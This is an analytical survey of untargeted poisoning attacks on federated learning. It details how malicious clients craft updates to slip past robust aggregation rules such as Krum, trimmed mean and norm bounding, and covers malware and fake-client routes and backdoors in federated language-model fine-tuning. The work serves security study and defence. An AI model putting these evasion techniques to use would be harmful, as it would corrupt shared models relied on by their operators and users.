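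Plain averaging did best against this attack because it dilutes the malicious shift. With 24 per cent of the clients malicious and z = 1.5, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues suggest that the attacker could have one client send a huge update, in case the server uses plain averaging, and have the others send small shifts.

The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) claims that fewer than 25 per cent of clients can halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, a harder set of photographs. The review discussion, recorded on the paper's NeurIPS page, led to a request to clarify the setting, because some of the defeated rules might still be robust under the conditions for which they were designed. The qualification is fair, since Krum's guarantee, for instance, holds only when honest updates differ little, whereas the attack is most useful when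 they differ a lot. Baruch and colleagues attribute the greater damage on CIFAR10 to greater disagreement between clients.

### Pushing against the direction of learning

An attacker that knows which way each parameter is moving can push it the other way. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, define s_j as +1 if parameter j would increase in the current round without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. If w is the global model that the server would compute without the attack and w′ the one it computes under attack, the attacker maximises

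Σ s_j (w_j − w′_j)

This objective rewards movement against the honest direction and penalises movement with it. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the distance between w and w′ regardless of direction. That worked about as well against Krum but much less well against the trimmed mean and the median.

The seven-client example shows the solution for the trimmed mean and the median. If the parameter would increase, malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one; if it would decrease, they send values just above the highest. Fang and colleagues state that this is optimal for their objective. Values further out would have the same effect but be easier to detect. An attacker that doesn't know the honest extremes can estimate them from its own clients and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

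For Krum, the malicious clients all send nearly the same model:

θ_t − λs

where s is the list of all the s_j. In other words, the malicious update is −λs, which moves every parameter by the same amount λ against the honest direction. The attack starts from the global model the clients have just received. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the model Krum would otherwise have selected, and found that less effective. To set λ, they begin with an upper limit that they derive from the distances between models, and halve it until Krum selects the malicious model in a simulation.

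With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model on its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the malicious model, 19 of these neighbours are near-copies of it and add almost nothing to its score, so only 59 honest models add much, while all 78 neighbours may add to an honest model's score. The malicious model can therefore be about a third further from the honest ones, in squared distance, and still be selected.

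Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client took part in every round and took one training step per round, and the data differed moderately from client to client. The table gives the accuracy of neural networks on MNIST, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. An attacker with partial knowledge has only its own clients' data and models, while one with full knowledge has every client's.

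| Data | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 89% | 25% | 23% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| MNIST | Median | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 84% | 10% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 90% | 74% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 91% | 79% | 71% |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 71% | 27% | 19% |
| CH-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 83% | 31% | 31% |
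| CH-MNIST | Median | 83% | 43% | 37% |

Krum does worst because it uses a single update, so when it selects a malicious one, honest clients contribute nothing. The other two rules always retain some influence from honest clients, but the losses on the tissue images are severe under all three. The damage comes from the coordination and direction of the malicious updates, since MNIST accuracy hardly changed when malicious clients sent random values drawn to resemble honest ones.

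In most cases the attacker lost little by not seeing the honest updates. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, an attacker using only its own 20 clients correctly guessed the direction of change for 76 per cent of the parameters on average. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, it was correct for 72 per cent. Wrong guesses help training, but correct ones outnumber them by about three to one.

The attacks generally became effective once 10 to 15 per cent of the clients were malicious, and more effective as clients' data became more varied. They did less damage when the attacker poisoned only some of the rounds. Picking the best global model from the whole run instead of the last one helped only slightly. Even then, an attacker with partial knowledge cut MNIST accuracy under Krum from 90 to 31 per cent. The server also could not rely on a sudden rise in training error as a signal to go back to an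 earlier model, because the error kept falling until training converged.

### Optimising the size and choosing the direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack improves on these by searching for the largest effective γ, whereas Fang and colleagues stop at the first λ that works. It also tries three directions u: the reverse of the benign reference, scaled to length 1; the reverse of the reference's signs, as in Fang and colleagues' attack; and minus the standard deviation of each coordinate. The third, like the attack of Baruch and colleagues, moves parameters furthest where honest clients disagree most.

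The best direction depends on the task. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, using the standard deviations lowered the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the reversed reference and 16.3 for the reversed signs. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed reference raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the reversed signs lowered it by 24.1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that an attacker could predict the best direction by simulating training among its own clients.

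They also designed two attacks for an attacker that does not know the server's rule. Since most robust rules reject updates that lie far from the rest, these attacks simply keep the malicious update within the cluster of honest ones. Min-Max chooses the largest γ for which

max_i ‖Δ_m − Δ_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖

so that the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum requires instead that

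Σ_i ‖Δ_m − Δ_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

When the benign reference is the mean of the same honest updates, this condition allows the malicious update to be at most as far from the mean as the most distant honest update. In the seven-client example, both conditions allow the attackers to send 0.6, the lowest honest value. This lowers the trimmed mean to 0.8, the lowest value two malicious clients can produce.

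The next table shows their results on CIFAR10 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious, and all the clients had similar data. The attacker knew only its own clients' data. Only the Fang and tailored attacks also used knowledge of the server's rule. "Tailored" means the optimised attack with a γ chosen for that rule. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and random guessing would give 10. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) rejects updates whose direction differs too much from a weighted average of all the updates.

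| Rule | No attack | Fang | Tailored | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 35.4 | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 56.4 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 55.1 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 54.8 | 22.7 | 48.3 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 52.9 | 26.4 | 45.8 | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| AFA | 66.8 | 60.7 | 20.0 | 61.3 | 44.6 | 50.8 |

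Each accuracy is the highest that any global model reached during a run, averaged over three runs, so the final models may have been worse. Differences of a few points are unreliable. In some cases an attack did slightly more damage without the honest updates than with them, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance. But the tailored attack reduces accuracy by more than 34 points under every rule in the table, and the attacks that don't use knowledge of the rule often do nearly as much damage. Hiding the aggregation rule from clients would therefore give the server only limited protection. Fang and colleagues' earlier attacks depended more on knowing the rule. Their attack on the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, although it transferred to the median.

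On the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack took only 15.8 points off the accuracy when the attacker knew the honest updates, while the tailored attack took off 45.8. This gap is surprising because Fang and colleagues' attack is already optimal for their objective in that case, so a larger shift against the honest direction within each round cannot explain it. The likelier explanation is that the tailored attack is more consistent over time. On CIFAR10 it uses the standard deviations, so it pushes every parameter the same way in every round. An attack that opposes the honest direction has to reverse its push whenever that direction reverses, so some of its shifts cancel.

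The results vary greatly between tasks. On MNIST with similar clients, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with the median and only 1.8 with AFA. FEMNIST is more varied, with characters handwritten by 3,400 people, of whom the server picked 60 per round. On that dataset, Min-Max reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 7.1 per cent with Multi-Krum and from 84.6 to 10.6 per cent with AFA. The number of malicious clients also matters less for Krum than for the other rules. With 5 per cent of clients malicious, the tailored attack on Krum still reduced CIFAR10 accuracy to the level of guessing.

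Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the CIFAR10 test with the server picking 10 of the 50 clients in each round. The tailored attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 45 when every client took part. In many rounds the server picked few malicious clients or none, so honest training could undo part of the damage. Results from experiments with every client in every round therefore do not carry over directly to phones.

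### Attacks on stronger filters

A server that holds some trustworthy data can test the updates instead of only comparing them. Fang and colleagues proposed that it compute the new global model with and without each client's contribution, measure both on a small validation set, remove the f contributions that do the most harm, and apply a robust rule to the rest. With 100 validation images, filtering by loss raised the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST under attack from 77 to 88 per cent, fully restoring it. Krum's accuracy rose only from 28 to 42 per cent.

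Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that enormous updates defeat this filter. If the server uses a robust rule to compute the models it compares, that rule discards all the enormous updates, so leaving one out makes almost no difference. The filter then gives them about the same score as honest updates and lets some through. In their tests, this reduced every model's accuracy to that of random guessing. However, the argument seems to hold only if the server averages the updates that pass the filter. Fang and colleagues' design combines those updates with a robust rule, which should limit the effect of any enormous ones that remain.

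Their own defence, called divide-and-conquer (DnC), exploits the coordination the attack requires. To shift the aggregate, malicious updates must push in the same direction, which makes the full set of updates unusually spread out in that direction. DnC takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and scores each update by how far it lies from the average in that direction. It removes the highest-scoring updates, repeats this with other samples, and averages the updates it never removed.

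On CIFAR10 with AlexNet, the worst attack lowered accuracy by 36.8 points under the best of the earlier rules and by 6.1 points under DnC, even though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed one attack specifically to defeat DnC. On MNIST, the largest drop in accuracy fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. The earlier rules' failures therefore do not show that every rule must fail when a fifth of the clients are malicious. But DnC's theoretical guarantee assumes that honest clients have similar data. On the varied handwriting data, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim a substantial advantage for DnC over other rules only when the attacker does not know the honest updates.

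### Climbing the loss under a norm bound

None of the directions above comes from asking what would make the model worse. Projected gradient ascent, which Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced in their study of production systems, does this directly. A malicious client starts from the global model θ_t and trains as an honest client would, but with the sign of each step reversed:

θ ← θ + η_c ∇ℓ(θ; b)

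A malicious client starts from the current global model θ_t and takes steps that each increase the loss on a batch of ordinary data. It ends at a model θ′ and computes the update θ′ − θ_t, which is often too large to send unchanged. For example, a model with one parameter might have loss (θ − 3)²/2, a current value of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. After ten steps, an honest client reaches about 2.65, an update of 0.65, while a malicious client reaches about 0.41, an update of −1.59. The malicious update is larger because the slope gets steeper as the parameter moves away from 3.

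The attacker therefore shortens the update to the average length of the honest updates it knows. For a given aggregation rule, it then searches for the scaling factor that moves the server's result furthest from the benign reference. Under norm bounding the answer is simple. The rule accepts any direction, so the attacker makes the update exactly as long as the bound M allows:

Δ_m = (θ′ − θ_t) · M / ‖θ′ − θ_t‖

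Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows M.

A minority can reverse training because honest updates partly cancel one another. Suppose every update has length 1, but each honest one moves only 0.2 in the direction the honest updates share. The rest of each honest update reflects the client's own data and cancels out in the average. With 100 clients, 80 honest ones contribute 80 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.16 in the shared direction. If the 20 malicious ones all point the opposite way, they contribute −0.20, and the model moves backwards. In this example, the attacker needs just over a sixth of the clients. If each honest update moved 0.8 in the shared direction, the attacker would need about 44 per cent.

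Shejwalkar and colleagues devised the attack to test whether deployed systems are at risk, so most of their experiments use far smaller shares of malicious clients, but they also tested 10 per cent. At that share, on the handwriting data, the attacks did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding, although only the trimmed mean has a proof of robustness against that many malicious clients.

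## The case that deployed systems are hardly harmed

In the attacks that wreck training, the attacker typically controls about a fifth of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a fifth would be 200 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no realistic attacker could control that many, and that the number an attacker might actually control would do little harm even to a server with very simple defences. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, and much of their argument concerns how companies run federated learning in practice.

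### Two attackers and their limits

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two attackers practical: the model poisoner, which has the current global model and writes its updates directly, and the data poisoner, which corrupts samples before training starts and never sees the model. They exclude the other combinations by argument, without testing them. For example, they see no point in corrupting data afresh during training without access to the model, because the attacker would have nothing to react to.

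The paper labels its two attackers inconsistently. In its table of threat models, T4 is white-box model poisoning and T5 is no-box data poisoning. The surrounding text swaps these labels, but a later passage on existing attacks again uses T4 for model poisoning. The mismatch remains in the version accepted for a 2022 IEEE symposium. This affects no results, but a reader who looks up "T4" in the table may find the wrong attacker.

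Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could in practice compromise at most 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. For Gboard, that would be a million and 100,000 phones respectively. The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker does not need to break into the phone's software. The figures come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and the cited source is a 2020 Google workshop. They are informed guesses that nobody has checked against real attacks.

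The earlier work they reviewed on untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20 to 50 per cent of them malicious. Some newer work uses similar numbers. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which tries to lower a model's accuracy to a level the attacker chooses, uses 50 clients by default and 200 at most, and tests malicious shares of 5 to 20 per cent.

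### What malicious clients cost

An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their software, rent access to a network of phones that someone else has already infected, or infect phones through a popular app. It would also have to stay hidden from antimalware services and Android's own checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that it might need a team of engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. Such a team could make money more directly by stealing passwords, committing advertising fraud or spreading ransomware. Someone who could reach more than a tenth of the clients, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, could probably also take over the server and would not need to use clients for poisoning.

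At $25 each, phones for a fifth of Gboard's clients would cost $5 billion, phones for 0.1 per cent would cost $25 million, and phones for 0.01 per cent would cost $2.5 million. But the cost depends on the number of phones, which a percentage limit doesn't show. If an app has a million clients, $2.5 million buys 100,000 phones, which would make up about 9 per cent of the enlarged population. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply their limits to all cross-device systems, including those with only a few thousand clients, but the cost argument supports the limits much better for an app as large as Gboard than for a small one.

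The argument that attackers could commit more profitable crimes has a similar weakness, because it applies only to criminals who want money. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves justify studying untargeted attacks with the example of a company that wants to make a competitor's service slightly worse, which advertising fraud would not do.

### How often the server picks a malicious client

A malicious phone can't affect the model until the server selects it. The table gives the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client, calculated as before, for three values of n, the number of clients chosen. Shejwalkar and colleagues used 50 in one of their experiments and mention up to 5,000 for production systems. Google's system typically picks a few hundred.

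| Malicious share | 50 chosen | 300 chosen | 5,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 26% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If each round samples 50 clients and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. At 0.1 per cent, about one round in 20 does, and only about one in 840 includes two or more. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on robust rules generally became effective once 10 to 15 per cent of the participants were malicious, which means at least five clients out of 50. With 0.1 per cent of all clients malicious, five or more would appear together in about two rounds in a billion.

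Long gaps between attacks also prevent small shifts from adding up. In the earlier example, if honest updates close a hundredth of the gap between a parameter and its best value each round, an attacker that pushes the parameter by 0.16 every round holds it 16 away from that value. If the attacker can push only once in 20 rounds, the parameter never gets more than about 0.9 away, and with one push in 200 rounds, never more than about 0.19. A lone attacker among 50 clients would also usually push less hard than a group making up a fifth of the clients.

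The attacker still has the current model whenever it attacks, but it loses the chance to repeat the attack and can't see the model in between.

When a server picks more clients per round, it picks malicious ones more often, but their expected share stays the same. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to attacks on robust rules. It did matter under plain averaging, where one enormous update can ruin the model however many honest clients take part. A server that averages 5,000 updates per round would receive a malicious one every two or three rounds even if only 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious. Results for plain averaging with 25 or 50 clients per round are therefore weak evidence about a system that picks thousands.

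### What the experiments found

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they split each of the 3,400 writers' data into ten parts to make 34,000 clients with about 20 images each. They divided CIFAR10, a set of photographs, among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shoppers' records sorted into 100 classes, among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. Training lasted 1,000 rounds for CIFAR10 and 500 for the others.

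The next table gives Shejwalkar and colleagues' summary of their results for plain averaging, measured as accuracy. They report that plain averaging is the only rule applications use in practice, so these results are the closest to existing systems.

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
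| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are unreliable. The table uses those from the paper's introduction, where data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and model poisoning lowers it by 10. The results section reports losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 from model poisoning, and gives the accuracy without an attack as 82.3 per cent. Neither rounding nor an accidental swap of the two attacks can explain the difference. The accepted version contains both sets of figures. For Purchase, the accuracy without an attack is 85.4 per cent in the introduction but 81.2 per cent in the description of the experiments.

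The discrepancy matters because a loss of 2 points and a loss of 10 support different conclusions. In their handwriting example, Shejwalkar and colleagues count a loss of 3 to 7 points as significant for a production system. By that standard, model poisoning did significant damage on CIFAR10 and Purchase, and on FEMNIST too if the introduction is right. Yet they conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

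The data-poisoning results probably overstate the danger. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 mislabelled samples for FEMNIST and Purchase and on 50,000 for CIFAR10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for a malicious client to have at most 100 times as much data as an honest one, or about 2,000 samples for FEMNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR10. On those two datasets, they found negligible damage even when malicious clients had up to 1,000 times the normal amount of data, as long as no more than 1 per cent of clients were malicious. They therefore recommend a cap on how much data a client may use. A data poisoner could not easily evade the cap, because the client still runs the genuine training program, which can enforce it.

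The robust rules did much better than plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against the attacks of Baruch and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, as well as their own gradient ascent. At the shares of malicious clients they consider practical, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset. When they raised the malicious share to 1 per cent, the drop was still below one point in most settings. Changing the amount of data honest clients held had no clear effect on the damage. With about 50 images per client on CIFAR10 or 200 on FEMNIST, the robust rules almost completely neutralised every attack, even at malicious shares well above the practical limits.

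Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm bounding is enough and question the need for more elaborate defences. In their comparison on CIFAR10 without an attacker, norm bounding and the trimmed mean reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, the same as plain averaging. Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent and Bulyan 81.1, but Krum reached only 46.9. A server that used Krum would lose about 40 points of accuracy to protect itself from attacks that lower accuracy far less at realistic shares of malicious clients. Multi-Krum hardly lowers accuracy, but it compares every pair of updates, so with 5,000 clients per round it needs roughly 5,000 times as much computation as norm bounding.

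### A tenth of a malicious client

A 0.01 per cent share of malicious clients is hard to test in experiments of this size, because it amounts to 3.4 clients on FEMNIST, half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR10. The description of the experiments does not explain how fractions of a client were handled.

Shejwalkar and colleagues may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of one in 10,000. The server would then have received an average of 2.5 malicious updates per training run on FEMNIST or CIFAR10, and 1.25 on Purchase. About 8 per cent of CIFAR10 runs and 29 per cent of Purchase runs would have contained no attack. Or they may have rounded up to one malicious client. The true share on CIFAR10 would then have been 0.1 per cent, ten times the stated figure, and that client would have taken part in about 25 of the 1,000 rounds.

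The model-poisoning figures for plain averaging are therefore hard to interpret. This matters less for the robust rules, because they also held up in most settings when 1 per cent of clients were malicious (10 clients on CIFAR10, 50 on Purchase and 340 on FEMNIST).

### Measuring damage by the best round

Shejwalkar and colleagues define the impact of an attack as

I = max_t a_t − max_t a′_t

where a_t is the global model's accuracy after round t without the attack and a′_t is its accuracy with the attack. Each maximum is the highest accuracy in any round of training. If a model does well for a while and then collapses, the collapse does not count.

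This is a serious problem for plain averaging. The model poisoner multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10^20, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that a single such update completely ruins the global model and prevents any further learning. An attacked run would then train normally until the first malicious update, and its model would be useless from then on. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, the first malicious update arrives by round 139 in half of all runs and within the 500 rounds in about 92 per cent.

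Suppose that a FEMNIST model would reach 82 per cent accuracy without an attack and stay there. Under attack, it climbs to 78 per cent by round 139 and then drops to about 1.6 per cent, the rate for random guessing among 62 kinds of character. The reported impact is 4 points because it is measured from the best model, although the final model is worthless. The small losses under plain averaging may therefore show mainly that the model had learned a good deal before the first malicious update arrived. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the small losses by the many rounds that contain no malicious client. That is true, but by their own account one malicious client in one round is enough to ruin the model. Measuring the best model's accuracy does not establish their claim that the final model converges with high accuracy.

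Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the robust rules for late damage in a separate experiment, which extended training to 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious and used the strongest model-poisoning attack on each rule. Accuracy continued to rise under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 per cent under norm bounding. This is good evidence that the robust rules do not just postpone a collapse. They report no such test for plain averaging.

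One defense of the measure is that a server can save earlier models and return to the best one. The server would need to measure accuracy somehow, but a drop to random guessing is easy to notice. However, a server that watches for such failures could more easily reject an update that is 10^20 times too long, and it would then no longer be using plain averaging. The experiments are good evidence for norm bounding at realistic shares of malicious clients, but they do not show that a server can safely do without any check.

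Chen and colleagues propose measuring the damage at the end of training instead. They average the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds:

(1/|L|) Σ_{t∈L} (a_t − a′_t)

where L is the set of those rounds and |L| is their number. In the FEMNIST example, this gives about 80 points instead of 4. They also report how much the loss varies over those rounds, since an attack that succeeds only now and then could look strong or weak depending on where training happens to stop. Their measure suits an operator that deploys the latest model, and the measure of Shejwalkar and colleagues suits one that can identify and keep the best.

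### Banks and hospitals

Random selection offers no protection in cross-silo learning, because every organisation takes part in every round. One malicious silo among 50 supplies 2 per cent of the updates each time, and one among ten supplies 10 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead argue that an outsider would find it hard to break into the professionally maintained software of a bank or hospital and stay there, and that a participant bound by contracts would risk being sued or prosecuted if it attacked the others. They conclude that model poisoning is impractical in this setting and do not test it.

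They do test data poisoning by the silos' own customers. In their experiments with 50 silos, a small percentage of customers supplied mislabelled data, each contributing 100 times the normal amount. These customers either belonged to a few silos or were spread evenly over all of them. The damage was negligible in both cases, even with plain averaging, because honest silos outnumbered poisoned ones in the first case and honest customers outnumbered malicious ones within each silo in the second.

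The argument about model poisoning is plausible, but it concerns law and corporate security and has little to do with federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues also give competing banks as an example of clients that do not trust one another. A dishonest bank controls its own client, so it would not have to break into anything, and under plain averaging it would not need accomplices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that data breaches are usually brief and steal information without changing the infrastructure, whereas model poisoning requires a lasting presence. But under plain averaging, an intruder that controls one silo for one round can ruin the current model. The server could restore an earlier copy, and with only a few dozen known participants it has a good chance of identifying the one responsible.

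### A second study of practical conditions

In 2026, Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a software framework for testing attacks under more realistic conditions. Their standard experiment has 100 clients, between 1 and 10 per cent of them malicious. In each round, the server picks 10 clients at random and averages their updates without any defence. The clients differ in their data, slower devices do less training, and poor connections prevent some updates from arriving. They used six datasets, two each of images, text and tables, and trained for 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on the rest. For comparison, they repeated the tests under ideal conditions, in which most of these differences disappear.

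Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised experiments substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning, but their published results so far cover only backdoor attacks. Although the framework includes untargeted attacks, including those of Fang and colleagues and Baruch and colleagues, they left out those results as incomplete.

Even for backdoors, the results were mixed. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions. Under practical conditions, only one of the four attacks tested on Texas100, a set of hospital records, remained consistently effective, though several attacks still often succeeded on the photographs of CIFAR10 and on both text datasets. On the shopping records, one backdoor attack reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed. Chen and colleagues count this collapse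 against the attack because it would give the attacker away, but it would have achieved an untargeted attacker's aim.

For the same reason, their recommendation to exclude attackers that greatly enlarge their updates does not carry over to untargeted attacks. Enlarged updates visibly lower the model's accuracy, which a backdoor attacker avoids in order to stay hidden. An untargeted attacker wants accuracy to fall. It may have reasons to avoid an obvious collapse, but enlarging its updates is the simplest way to do damage under plain averaging.

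Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show the effect of random selection, and both also need care. The first assumes that an attacker must be 99 per cent certain of having at least four malicious clients among the ten selected. They calculate that 71 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious. That figure treats the ten choices as independent. If the server picks ten different clients, the attacker would need only 69, which hardly changes the point. But the requirement itself is severe, because under plain averaging a single malicious client can be enough.

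The second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues say that an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001 per cent chance of happening if the server picks a tenth of the clients each time. This is 0.1^5, the probability that one particular client takes part in five particular rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be selected each time. With 10 malicious clients among 100, at least one is among the ten selected with probability

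1 − C(90, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.67

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The chance that this happens in five given rounds is 0.67^5, or about 13 per cent, which is some 13,000 times higher than their figure. Over a long training run, such a sequence is almost certain to occur, and the average wait for the first one is about 20 rounds.

The two teams also mean very different things by "practical". Chen and colleagues make 1 to 10 per cent of clients malicious, which is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01 per cent limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues say they study cross-device learning, which typically involves thousands to billions of clients, but they use only 100, so they could not have tested a share below 1 per cent.

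### Malware and fake clients

The strongest objection to the limits of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent is that an attacker may have easier ways to obtain clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept that an attack coordinated across many phones is impractical. To control 20 per cent of a million clients, an attacker would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact with one another or with a central machine. Firewalls could detect the traffic, and losing the central machine could end the attack. Mouri and colleagues propose malware that spreads to many phones and then works independently on each one.

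They describe how this might work against a system such as Gboard. The malware arrives through an unknown security flaw, a malicious app or a tampered software update. It waits until it detects that the phone is taking part in federated learning, then intercepts the training and alters the update, using only the phone's own data and the models the server sends it. As precedents for such stealthy software, they cite Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment.

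The scenario is hypothetical, and Mouri and colleagues do not estimate what share of an app's users such malware could reach. A fifth of Gboard's clients would be 200 million phones. Infecting a million of them would take a very large campaign, but would reach only 0.1 per cent of clients. That share is ten times the limit for model poisoning, but the robust rules held up at that level for 5,000 rounds. Independent operation would remove some of the work, but someone would still have to figure out how the app trains its model, hide the malware, and update it whenever the app changes. For an app with a million users, the same campaign might reach a large share of clients, depending on how many of the infected phones have the app.

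Fake clients could be cheaper still. The attacker runs programs that imitate phones, so it does not have to buy or infect any, and it can run many of these programs on one computer. Mouri and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that use fake clients, MPAF and PoisonedFL, but consider malware more realistic because a server that verifies its clients may detect the imitations. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker can operate millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means their limits hold only if the server can tell a real phone from an imitation. A malicious client then costs around $25, but it may cost almost nothing if the server cannot detect fakes.

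### Language models and volunteers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested small image classifiers and a simple network for shopping records. Companies and researchers now also use federated learning to fine-tune language models already trained on a large body of text. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of untargeted poisoning in such fine-tuning at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. Recent security experiments on such fine-tuning mostly concern backdoors.

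*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on language models trained to follow instructions. When 2 per cent of the data on affected clients was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70 per cent of the time, and from 6 per cent upwards it worked about 95 per cent of the time. However, an untargeted attacker needs the model's general performance to fall, and in this study it did not noticeably do so.

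The number of malicious clients mattered more in *FedGraph* (2026). With plain averaging, one standard backdoor attack succeeded 13 per cent of the time with one malicious client, 15 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three. The reported detection rates imply that there were only ten clients, so even one malicious client was a tenth of them.

Evidence from other models does not fill the gap. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports an attack in which malicious clients labelled circles as donuts while an image classifier was being fine-tuned. The model lost nearly all ability to recognise circles, which made up a tenth of the test images, so its overall accuracy fell by 9.7 points. The malicious clients held about 21 per cent of the circles used for training, again far above a production share. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025)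 comes closer to the right scale, with 5,600 clients training a text sentiment classifier. It found only modest differences between backdoor attacks with 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent of clients malicious, or about 6 and 56 clients. If the same were true of untargeted attacks, keeping the malicious share low would help less than the selection arithmetic suggests. But a backdoor only has to change the model's response to unusual inputs, which honest clients' data may do little to correct, whereas honest training works directly against a general loss of accuracy.

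The argument from cost is harder to make for training open to volunteers. An attacker can join with their own computer instead of breaking into other people's devices, and a project with a few hundred participants may select each of them often. No one appears to have published a measurement of untargeted poisoning in a real training run of this kind either.

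## What the current global model gives the attacker

An attacker that breaks into a phone's federated-learning software gains a copy of the current global model θ_t and the freedom to send the server any update it likes. Published model-poisoning attacks generally use both, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage depends on knowing the model. If the server simply averages the updates, an attacker can ruin the model without knowing θ_t. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments on plain averaging, the model poisoner multiplied its update by an enormous number, and a random vector multiplied by the same number would also have ruined the model. Knowing θ_t matters once the server limits the size of updates or rejects unusual ones.

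### What an attacker can compute from it

An attacker can use the current global model θ_t and the data on its own clients to compute a benign reference, which is an estimate of the updates honest clients would send. A Little Is Enough, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, needs the average and spread of each parameter. Fang and colleagues' attacks need the sign of each entry in the reference, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's need the whole vector. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) points out that A Little Is Enough computes its average from the genuine updates of the compromised clients. The attacker therefore needs clients with real data, not just programs that imitate clients.

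The attacker can also find the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current parameters θ_t. Projected gradient ascent does this by training from θ_t with the sign of each step reversed. If clients took only one step, the result would be the honest update with its sign reversed. With several steps, it differs from the reversed honest update, because an honest client moves to where the loss is flatter and a malicious one to where it is steeper.

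The gradient's direction is valuable because models have so many parameters. In a model with 1.66 million parameters, a random vector typically has only about 1/1,300 of its length along the gradient, so a small random update changes the loss about 1/1,300 as much as one of the same size along the gradient. This helps explain why random values drawn to resemble honest updates did almost no damage in Fang and colleagues' tests.

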